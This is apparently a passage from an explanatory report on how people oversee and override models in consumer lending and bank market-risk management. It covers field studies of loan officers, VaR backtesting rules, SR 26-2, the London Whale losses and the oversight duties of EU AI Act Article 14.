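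Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers moved credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. If they had chosen these customers badly, defaults should have risen, so they had probably found some whom the model underrated.

The experiment compares more discretion with less, because suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model. Across the sample, actual lending differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The main measure of default was also mild: it counted payments that became overdue by the following month, many of which the customer may have made soon afterwards. (Costello also sits on the advisory board of the company that runs the service.)

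Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that let AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, which made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. It also wanted to attract a wider range of businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more.

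The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender assigns the case to an officer at random. The officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour, together with the employee who took the application, and then makes the final decision.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the lender had followed the AI. As a share of the amount borrowed, the officers added an average of 0.209% per loan, or 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

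The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In one example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid on the same schedule. The lender would then have made 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with a gain of 2,442 yuan.

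But the AI's version earns more on each yuan lent, about 7.0% compared with 5.9%. The officer makes more profit overall by lending twice as much. In the whole sample, officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended and made 8.6% more profit. Lending more is worthwhile if the lender has money to spare and borrowers repay the larger loans as reliably. This lender rarely lost the money it had lent, partly because its collectors can put pressure on borrowers through relatives and business partners, and because China has no personal bankruptcy, so officers who lend as generously elsewhere might do much worse.

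The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. Chen and colleagues assume that, had the lender followed this advice, it would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate, and that this person would have repaid exactly as the real borrower did. The comparison therefore cannot show whether officers were right to make their most important overrides, which were approving loans the AI had recommended refusing.

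The average gain is thus weak evidence that officers are worth employing. Chen and colleagues were more interested in when officers help. Their results, converted here into yuan per 100,000 borrowed, compare loans that had a given feature with loans that did not:

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +460 |
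| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +370 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14% | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Officer was behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −700 |
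| Employee who took the application worked in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −480 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −380 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −230 |

When the analysis includes all twelve features at once, the effects of business prospects and document requests become too weak to distinguish from chance.

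### What the officer knows

The positive effects in the table all involve soft information. In one case, an officer learned that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. In another, the borrower's two daughters had little debt of their own and were willing to support the business. A model given only the rising debt can't take these facts into account.

The link between soft information and profit is less certain than it appears in the table, because officers choose what to write. An officer who wants to double a credit limit has to justify it, so larger increases may come with longer comments. Larger loans also score better on this measure of profit. Some of the apparent benefit of soft information could therefore come from loan size.

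The trade-credit experiment avoids this problem because suppliers received the slider at random. The slider helped mainly with customers about whom the model had little information, namely private companies without social media accounts. A supplier may know such a customer well from regular orders and phone calls. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when customers were publicly listed or active on social media. Costello and colleagues chose these groups after the experiment, which makes a chance finding more likely, although earlier research on lending gave them good reason to expect this pattern.

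This suggests that human knowledge becomes less useful as models gain access to more data. Loan officers could once learn things from a company's website or social media page that weren't in the credit file. They lose that advantage when the model reads the same page, but they can still get information the model can't, for example by phoning the owner's daughters.

Liu found that officers could have useful soft information and still do worse than a machine overall. He measured soft information as the difference between the amount an officer lent and the amount predicted by the model that imitated that officer. This difference could also reflect the officer's mood, but it helped predict which loans would be profitable, and mood alone should not do that. Officers who used more soft information by this measure also had lower default rates.

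Bad figures that stood out made these officers too pessimistic about the data, but also led them to look for more soft information, for example by phoning the borrower to ask why cash flow had dropped. A lender could avoid much of the pessimism and still get the soft information by having a model assess the figures and an officer phone the borrower.

The car underwriters probably had less to contribute. They received applications through dealers, and nothing in the published results suggests that they regularly spoke to borrowers.

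### What the officer gains from a deal

The car lender required high-risk borrowers to get an exception and pay a higher interest rate if they wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win such a deal therefore had a reason to keep the loan just below 125% and offer a low rate.

Jansen and colleagues found signs of this. Just below the limit, the underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. Relative to the machine's rates, the underwriters also charged these borrowers 0.27 points less than usual. After three years, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points lower on the machine's loans than on the underwriters' loans. The difference in profit rate was 7.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for all loans.

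So the machine's advantage came partly from the underwriters' incentives. The underwriters may have known that these loans were risky and made them anyway to win the business. The lender might have closed some of the gap by changing how it rewarded its staff, without automating anything.

Taking more risk can also make sense. In the trade-credit experiment, suppliers with the slider had worse payment results from customers who bought from many suppliers, but their total orders grew by 68% more than those of the other suppliers. Suppliers earn money on the goods they sell and lose it on unpaid bills, but the model was trained only to predict late payment. The order figures cover each supplier's whole business, so Costello and colleagues couldn't check whether the extra orders came from the customers who received more credit.

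At the Chinese lender that brought its officers back, a home province shared by officer and borrower was linked to a loss of about 1,000 yuan per 100,000. This is one of the more convincing results in the table because the lender assigned cases at random, so officers could not pick applicants from their own province. If officers had understood borrowers from their own province better, their contribution should have been larger.

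The lender also put pressure on its officers by showing how many loans each had approved on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who were behind the usual pace made less profitable decisions. Until July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and they had reason to focus on the number of approvals. It then began evaluating officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months.

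After the new evaluation policy took effect, family support and business prospects were linked to larger gains. The losses linked to a shared province and to remote areas became too small to distinguish from chance. But the loss from being behind schedule grew, as did the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to distrust of the AI. Signs of fatigue became statistically significant for the first time. Officers may have worked harder on each case while still having to approve as many. The lender also separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the policy may not have caused all of these changes.

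### Fatigue, distrust and the reasons on the screen

Officers contributed less at the busiest times of day, from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., and around public holidays. Chen and colleagues interpret this as mental fatigue. The effect at peak hours is small, and officers have some control over when they finish a case, so they may leave certain kinds of loan until the end of the day. A lender could test for fatigue by giving officers similar cases at random times.

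The evidence that officers distrust the model is harder to interpret. One officer told the researchers that more than ten years of experience had given the officers better judgement than the model. But the largest effect in the table concerns borrowers with loans from other lenders, which does not directly measure the officers' attitude. Chen and colleagues argue that AI is better at such complicated cases and that officers who change its recommendations anyway probably distrust it. The officers might instead have trusted the AI but misjudged the other debts. Asking for documents that the AI has already processed is a more direct sign of distrust, although it can also be a sensible check.

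Staff need some way to tell which recommendations to distrust. "The Power of Disagreement", a field experiment by Tian Lu and his co-authors, varied whether loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind a model's recommendation. Lu describes the findings in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview. Evaluators who could see the reasons did not disagree with the model much more often, but they were more likely to overrule it when its reasons seemed inconsistent, and these overrides were more likely to improve the decision. Too many overrides made the results worse.

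Suppose a model recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan, and the main reasons listed include both high monthly sales and very low income. Both could be true, but the combination is odd enough to check. The officer might find that the software had missed one of the shop's bank accounts. Without the reasons, the officer would have to rely on a general impression of the applicant to judge the recommendation.

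The interview gives no sample size or figures for the improvement. Lu says evaluators wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. To measure this, the researchers must have known or estimated whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the interview does not cover how they did so.

Explanations did not reduce losses in the fraud experiments, but the analysts in those experiments usually had only the data on their screens. A loan evaluator may be able to investigate an explanation that seems strange. The fraud experiments were also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

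The instructions that come with a tool may matter as much as the explanations. The suppliers who received the slider also got an email telling them to move it if they had information of their own about a customer. This encouraged them to consider what they knew that was missing from the model's data. Banks that require a reason for each override encourage loan officers to do the same, although the extra effort may also discourage some good overrides.

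### Does human review make lending fairer?

Reducing wrongful refusals helps applicants, but it may help some groups more than others. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 men and 50 women, and officers reverse 30 of the men's refusals and 10 of the women's. Wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 60, but women's share of them rises from half to two-thirds. Lu's interview describes the fall in wrongful refusals as a gain in fairness but does not break it down by group.

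Interviews with people in the industry suggest that reviewers can make lending either more or less fair. For *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues interviewed 19 experts in Germany, ten of whom worked for lenders. They studied consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The banks' software used fixed rules and showed a green, yellow or red light. A yellow light sent the application to a risk analyst, as in a referral band, and staff could also overrule a green or red light in special cases.

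Some of these special cases involved people whose circumstances did not fit the standard application. One bank employee described arranging a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Another had a customer who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing a pension in ten months. The payment would easily cover the time in between, but the software treated the customer as having no income, so a bank that always followed it would have refused an affordable loan.

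The same freedom let staff refuse applicants for poor reasons. One adviser said that colleagues sometimes turned down a business because another company in its industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher described a bank that would reject an application when the employee had a bad gut feeling, even if everything else looked good. A bank that doesn't ask for a reason can't tell whether such a feeling came from something real that the employee noticed or from prejudice.

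Züger and colleagues conducted interviews but did not measure lending decisions, so they could not determine which effect is larger. The loans to borrowers from an officer's own province raise a similar concern. If officers were lenient with these borrowers, applicants from elsewhere had to meet a stricter standard. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated lending reduced discrimination, but a model can also learn discrimination from past decisions.

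A lender could test whether its reviewers reduce sex discrimination by giving them pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, along with the model's recommendations. Suppose the model recommends approving 80% of the men and 70% of the women. The reviewers reduce discrimination if the gap is smaller after their review. The lender should then repeat the test with recommendations that treat men and women equally. If the reviewers then approve 78% of the men and 72% of the women, they are adding discrimination that was not in the recommendations.

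Züger and colleagues point out that employees may be less willing to depart from a recommendation if they fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision. This fear mainly hurts applicants whom the software recommends refusing, because a bank notices when a borrower defaults but not when it wrongly refuses someone.

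## How do banks oversee market-risk models whose single outputs nobody reviews?

Each evening a bank's software combines thousands of positions in bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives into a few estimates of how much the bank could lose. A loan officer can look at one borrower and decide that the credit model is wrong, but a market-risk manager can't check a single estimate this way. If the estimate is £41 million, nobody can tell by looking at it whether £50 million would have been right, and the next day's result rarely settles the question. People therefore oversee the model itself by testing it, limiting what traders can do with its figures and replacing it if it performs badly.

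### Two ways to measure a possible loss

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If L is the next day's loss (a gain counts as a negative loss) and α is the confidence level, for example 99%, then

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on the worst days, meaning the worst 1 − α of them:

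ES(α) = 1 / (1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

Suppose a portfolio had these losses over 20 days, in millions of pounds, sorted from the worst day to the best:

12, 8, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −2, −2, −3, −3, −4, −5, −6

The loss was £5 million or less on 18 of the 20 days, so the 90% VaR is £5 million. The 90% ES is the average loss on the two worst days, which is £10 million. If the worst loss had been £40 million instead of £12 million, VaR would still be £5 million, but ES would rise to £24 million.

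Historical simulation, a common method, applies the market movements of each past day to the positions a bank holds now, because the bank's own past results came from different positions. JPMorgan's annual report for 2024 describes a VaR of this kind based on the previous 12 months. With 250 past days, the 99% VaR is the third-largest simulated loss. ES at 97.5%, the level in the newer global rules, is roughly the average of the six largest. Either figure therefore depends on a handful of days, and it will be low after a calm year even if markets are about to become volatile.

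If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are nearly equal, with the 99% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% ES at 2.34. They differ more when extreme losses are more common than the curve predicts.

### What the figures control

Risk managers use VaR to set trading limits. Suppose a desk, a group of traders with a common strategy, has a VaR limit of £5 million and a current VaR of £4.6 million. If a new trade would raise its VaR to £5.3 million, the desk has to sell something else or ask for a higher limit. Banks also set limits that don't depend on the VaR model, such as a maximum position size or a maximum loss if interest rates rise by 0.01 percentage points.

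The figures also affect how much capital the bank must hold. The *Internal models approach*, part of the global standards set by the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, requires a bank to multiply its modelled risk by at least 1.5, and by as much as 2 if losses exceed VaR too often. Leaving out the other parts of the calculation, a modelled risk of £200 million would require £300 million to £400 million of capital.

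A lower risk figure gives traders more room and shareholders a better return. At least until losses occur, almost everyone whose work involves the model benefits if it underestimates risk.

### Where machine learning comes in

To run a historical simulation on 100,000 positions using 250 past days, a bank has to calculate 25 million prices each night. At a hundredth of a second each, that would take one processor about 69 hours.

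Machine learning can shorten this. Engineers run the slow pricing formula on many examples and train a neural network to imitate it. The network then approximates prices almost instantly. However, a network that has learned mostly from ordinary market conditions may be inaccurate on the extreme days that determine VaR and ES.

A second use is to generate scenarios. A model trained on past markets produces artificial days, including some that combine price movements that have never occurred together. These could make up for the lack of large price movements in a calm year's data, but nobody can compare an artificial crisis with a real one. Validators can only check whether the artificial days resemble real ones in general, for example in how often shares and bonds fall together.

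Anomaly checks are easier to oversee. If someone enters a bond price of 98.4 as 9.84, historical simulation will include a fictitious 90% loss. A learned model can flag the price for an analyst to check, much as ERCOT's tool is meant to flag faulty market data.

The official framework still relies mainly on classical statistics. The examples in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* are regression models, which banks should support with measures of fit, and formulas fitted to option prices. It is unclear how many banks have moved beyond these methods. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75% of financial firms used AI, most often for internal processes, cybersecurity and fraud detection, but these categories are too broad to show how many market-risk models contain machine learning.

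### Backtesting

Banks test VaR by comparing it with actual losses. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. A correct 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days, or about a year.

The Basel Committee requires banks to count exceptions in two ways. The first uses the actual result, which includes trades made during the day that the model could not account for. The second uses a hypothetical result, which assumes that the bank kept the previous evening's positions. The bank uses the higher count and leaves fees out of both, since steady fee income could hide a bad model. A day with a missing VaR or result also counts as an exception, so system failures on bad days don't lower the count.

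Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in amber, and ten or more in red. In amber, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.92. In red it becomes 2, and the supervisor may forbid the model. The committee's probabilities for 250 independent days give the following chances of landing in each zone:

| Share of days on which the loss stays within VaR | Average exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
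|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model produces five or more exceptions about 11% of the time. A model with 98% coverage, which produces twice as many exceptions as it should, stays in the green zone 44% of the time. No single cut-off avoids both flagging correct models and passing inaccurate ones, so the committee created an amber zone in which supervisors can ask for more information.

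Suppose 90 of 100 banks have correct models and the other ten have models that cover losses on only 98% of days. In a typical year, about ten of the correct models and six of the bad ones would leave the green zone. Most of the warnings would concern correct models because there are so many more of them, which is also why most fraud alarms concern honest payments.

The test is also slow. If markets change and losses start to exceed a previously correct model's VaR on 3% of days, it takes 167 trading days on average, or about eight months, to collect five new exceptions. At 2%, it takes a year. Meanwhile, the bank continues to use the model for its limits and capital.

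The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses. If VaR is £5 million, a loss of £5.1 million and a loss of £50 million each count as one exception. The newer rules base capital on ES but still require backtesting of VaR, so a model can pass while seriously underestimating losses on the worst days. Exceptions also tend to cluster in a crisis, but the probabilities in the table assume that each day is independent.

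Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a bank's 99% VaR is really a 98% VaR. On a bell curve, a 99% VaR is about 13% higher than a 98% VaR, so the bank's capital multiplier rises by about 13%, from 1.5 to 1.7. The committee points out that the correction may need to be larger if extreme losses are common.

Exceptions also prompt someone to review a single output, because the bank must document and explain each one. An analyst might find that a trader took a large position at noon, which would not be a flaw in the model, or that the model lacked an important price. A normal year has two or three exceptions, so there is time to investigate each one properly.

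### Tests for each trading desk

A bank-wide figure can hide a bad model on one desk. The newer Basel rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), therefore also require tests of each desk that uses a model. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR, it must calculate its capital requirement with the regulator's standard formula instead of the model.

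This test is lenient. According to the same probabilities, a model that claims 99% coverage but actually has 95% would have 12 or fewer exceptions 52% of the time. It might still exceed the limit for the 97.5% VaR.

The more informative addition is the profit and loss attribution test. Traders' own systems calculate each day's hypothetical result with full pricing formulas, and the risk model calculates the same result with its simplifications. The test compares the two series over 250 days with two measures:

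- The Spearman correlation compares the order of the days. It is 1 if both systems rank the days identically from worst to best.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) measure compares the distributions. For every possible loss, the bank works out the share of days that were at least that bad in each system, and takes the largest difference.

A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the KS measure is below 0.09. It is red, and must use the standard formula, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the KS measure is above 0.12. A desk that is neither green nor red may keep its model.

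Suppose traders' systems show losses of at least £1 million on 50 days out of 250, but the risk model shows losses that large on only 15. Those are 20% and 6% of days, so the KS measure is at least 0.14 and the desk is rated red. The model has probably left out something that affects the desk's results, such as changes in the price of options.

Each ordinary day adds evidence to this test, while a backtest depends on two or three days a year. A bank could therefore find a missing risk before it causes a large loss. The test should also reveal when a neural network imitates the pricing formulas badly, though it will mostly detect errors that occur in normal markets. But if the traders' formulas are wrong and the risk model copies them, the two series will agree and the test will miss the error. NESO's engineers had a similar problem when their price warnings used the same faulty cost as the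 optimiser.

### When the new tests apply

Regulators have repeatedly postponed these rules, partly because none of them wants its own banks to face higher requirements first.

In the EU, the Basel III market-risk rules apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes three years of relief from the same date, including a multiplier that offsets the rules' effect on the capital of banks that would otherwise be worse off. The Commission adopted the relief on 4 June 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, or six if they extended the period.

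In Britain, the new rules for internal models start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the package. Banks keep their existing permissions until then, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). The bank supervisor, the PRA, wants to confirm that the attribution test's thresholds are right, so it has also proposed to collect results for three years, instead of one, before they can affect capital. This is sensible for an untried test, but a British desk could fail it until 2031 without any effect on its capital.

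The United States has only a proposal, from March 2026, which would replace VaR with ES for market-risk capital, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* adds that it would apply to the largest banks and to others with trading assets and liabilities of at least $5 billion or 10% of total assets. Banks could decide desk by desk whether a model was worth the cost of approval. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that the proposal had no deadline, which makes it hard for risk teams to get money for the work. In December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told a House committee that she expected to finish the rules soon, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*.

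### The people around the model

Several groups share the oversight, and each can stop something different:

- Developers choose the data and the method, and test the model before anyone uses it.
- Validators, who did not build the model, look for errors and can refuse to approve it or restrict its use.
- Risk managers set the limits, watch for breaches and tell desks to reduce their positions.
- Committees of senior managers approve temporary increases in limits and other exceptions.
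- Internal auditors check whether the other groups did their work.

None of them can react to a mistaken order in time, so trading systems also have hard stops, which are fixed rules that reject an order or cut off a trading program. Like an under-frequency relay on the grid, a hard stop needs no judgement when it acts.

An incident at Citigroup shows the difference between a hard stop and a warning. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to 2024 notices from the FCA and the PRA, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to a program that began to sell it. The trader cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion. A pop-up window had shown 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them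 all at once. The bank had no hard stop that would have rejected the whole order.

A trader who dismisses 711 warnings with one click is still formally overseeing the order. A rule rejecting any order above, say, $5 billion would have worked better than the trader's confirmation and would almost never have blocked a genuine order.

VaR limits are harder to turn into hard stops. A desk can exceed its limit without trading, because markets have become more volatile. If the system then blocked every order, it would also block the sales that would reduce the risk. A person has to decide whether the desk should sell at once, sell slowly to avoid moving the price, or keep the position under a temporary limit. This decision requires judgement, and the overseer usually has hours to make it, but can also give way to the traders.

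### SR 26-2 and effective challenge

In the United States, the main guidance on overseeing models is now SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Three federal bank regulators issued it jointly on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find the problems, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others, including the head of trading, to act on what they find. That standing corresponds to the authority to act that any overseer needs.

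Validation has three parts. Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data. If the theory behind the model is hard to assess, as it often is with machine learning, they may instead compare the model with others or use measures of how it reaches its results. They also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what happened and includes backtesting. They continue this work through monitoring as products, clients and markets change.

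Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs a model earlier, the regulators advise it to tell users about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. They also recommend more rigorous work on models that affect larger portfolios or serve more important purposes, so a bank can do less work on a minor forecasting tool than on its main VaR model.

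The guidance also covers credit models. Its definition of a model includes any complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, so it covers a probability-of-default (PD) scorecard. When the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. A bank's validators can therefore apply the same principles to a loan model, although the credit officers who override single ratings have a different job.

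SR 26-2 is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as law. The new approach should save banks some pointless paperwork. It may also weaken validators, who can no longer tell managers that examiners will insist on a particular test.

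The SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves in several steps) because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks have to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management. The guidance still covers other machine learning, so a neural network that approximates prices needs the usual validation. A scenario generator is technically a generative model, but it produces market data instead of text, and the guidance has no definition that settles whether it is excluded. A cautious bank would validate it anyway, since its output goes into VaR.

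The three regulators planned to ask banks about their use of AI. The OCC then released a supervisory framework for that use in November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the London Whale. The bank's task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published reports on the losses in early 2013. The case involved every layer of oversight that a bank would use for an AI model, although no AI was involved.

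In mid-January 2012 the Chief Investment Office, which held the positions, exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the limits instead of making the traders sell, and waited for a new VaR model, which staff expected to give lower figures.

For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. The switch ended the breach, although the positions had not shrunk. The Senate report concluded that the new model allowed the unit to take much more risk. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

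The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the spreadsheet calculated a change of 2.0% (4/204) instead of 3.9% (4/102). The task force thought this probably halved the measured volatility. It could not say how far the mistake had lowered VaR, partly because it did not know whether every instrument was affected.

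JPMorgan had an independent group to review models, and this group approved the new VaR model after only limited backtesting. The model's developer had never built one before. The group also knew about the manual spreadsheets and accepted a plan to automate them later. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the trading side had rushed the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook such flaws.

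Other figures were better warnings. The unit exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. By early March, a separate measure put the portfolio's potential loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. The unit's chief market-risk officer dismissed the figures as "garbage". On 23 March the head of the unit ordered the traders to stop trading. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

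After a thin review, managers accepted a model that halved the estimated risk. They also rejected a measure that showed a huge risk, though they had found no error in it. Both decisions favoured the traders. Neither was absurd by itself, since new models are often better than old ones and a risk figure that suddenly multiplies may well be a mistake. But staff searched much harder for faults in the unwelcome figure than in the welcome one.

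This differs from automation bias, since JPMorgan's managers were willing to distrust a model when they disliked its results. More training in critical thinking would not have helped much, because they were already questioning figures, but the wrong ones.

A bank can reduce this problem by setting the review procedure before anyone knows the new model's results. It could run the old and new models side by side for several months, keep the old limits in force, and require the developers to trace any large difference to particular changes. The reviewers at JPMorgan would then have had to explain the $66 million difference, and might have found the wrong formula. The same standard should apply whether the new figure is higher or lower.

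SR 11-7 had called for effective challenge nine months before the limit was breached, so the bank already had that principle to follow. A stricter definition of a model would not have protected it either. SR 26-2 excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model, but a VaR model that runs on spreadsheets still counts. A bank that validated only the theory and treated the spreadsheets as simple arithmetic would miss the same mistake.

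An error of this kind could be harder to find in a machine-learning model. A reviewer who opened the right spreadsheet could see the faulty formula. But if a neural network underestimated risk because it had learned mostly from calm markets, no single line would be wrong, and the reviewer would have only the test results to challenge the traders' confidence.

Even the old model's $132 million was far smaller than the loss. This VaR estimated what the bank might lose in one day, but the positions were so large that selling them took months and moved the price against the bank. A limit on position size would have been a better safeguard, and it would not have depended on either model.

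### Do similar models make banks act alike?

A model can be sound for one bank and still cause trouble if every bank uses a similar one. Suppose ten banks each hold £10 billion of the same bonds and are exactly at their VaR limits. If volatility doubles, VaR doubles too, and each bank has to halve its holding. Together they try to sell £50 billion, which lowers the price, raises volatility and leads to more selling. If five of the banks had models that used longer data histories, and their VaR rose by only 20%, those five would need to sell about £1.7 billion each, and total sales would be about £33 billion.

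Nothing in this example requires AI. Regulation itself makes models more alike, since the Basel desk tests require VaR to use the latest 12 months of data and weight each day equally. The backtesting multiplier can add to the effect, because a crisis causes exceptions at many banks at once, which raises their capital requirements when they can least afford it. In April 2020, after the coronavirus shook markets, the ECB temporarily lowered a different part of the multiplier to compensate.

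AI could make the problem worse if banks buy the same models or train their own on the same data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms might take increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the financial authorities of the largest economies, raised the same concern in November 2024.

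Both described a possible mechanism, but the available figures don't measure it. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. This figure includes banks that use the same language model to summarise emails, which doesn't make them trade alike, and leaves out banks that train their own models on the same 12 months of prices, even though those banks might trade very much alike. The FSB acknowledged in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data.

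A better test gives many firms the same shock and compares their responses. The Bank of England did this with about 50 firms in an exercise that ended in November 2024, and found that their combined reactions would amplify the shock in some markets. The exercise did not separate the effects of models from those of human decisions or shared funding needs, so it is evidence that firms can act alike, but not that AI causes them to.

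The EBA already collects part of what a more direct test would need. Every year it has banks calculate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios, mainly to find banks whose figures are suspiciously low. Supervisors usually treat differences between the banks' results as a defect, because banks with identical positions should hold similar capital, but some of those differences help keep the whole market stable. If the EBA repeated the calculation with a sudden rise in volatility, it could see how many banks would breach their limits on the same day, and whether the risk figures of banks with machine-learning models moved together more than those of other banks. A bank's own validators can't do this because they see only that bank's models.

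## What does the law require of human overseers, and what do firms report doing?

Consumer credit is the only one of the four uses where the law often gives people a clear right to have a human reconsider a machine's decision. Power grid rules cover operators' training and authority, and market-risk rules cover the independence of the people who check the model. Fraud screening has the fewest rules on oversight, even though a mistaken account freeze can do more harm than a refused loan.

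The two most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates what organisations do with personal data.

| Use | EU AI Act | Other main rules | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid balancing | High-risk only if the AI is a "safety component" | North American reliability standards; EU rules on grid operation | Hold a certificate and act to keep the grid reliable |
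| Fraud screening | Excepted from the high-risk list | GDPR, if an automatic decision seriously affects a customer; British conditions for delaying a payment | Review such a decision if the customer asks |
| Consumer credit | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | GDPR and consumer credit law in the EU; a revised version of the GDPR in Britain; Regulation B in the US | In the EU and Britain, review an automated decision on request; in the US, give the reasons for a refusal |
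| Market risk | Not on the high-risk list | Bank capital rules; in the US, the non-binding guidance SR 26-2 | Check the model independently and be able to make traders cut positions |

None of these rules makes a person approve every decision.

### Article 14, step by step

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and one of these duties is human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops a system) must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* has the text as at 27 July 2026, with a list of what the overseers must be able to do. For a credit model, the items might work like this:

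1. **Understand** what the system can and can't do. A loan officer should know, for example, that the model learned from very few self-employed borrowers.
2. **Monitor** its operation and notice anomalies, such as a doubling of refusals overnight because a data supplier changed its format.
3. **Remain aware of automation bias**, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.
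4. **Interpret** the output correctly, for example by knowing that a PD of 5% covers one year and not the whole loan.
5. **Override** the output, or decide not to use the system at all in a particular case.
6. **Stop** the system with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. A lender could send all new applications to staff.

The last step would be harder for a learned controller on a power grid. If an operator switched it off during a disturbance, the loss of its response could make the disturbance worse, so engineers would have to provide a simpler controller to take over.

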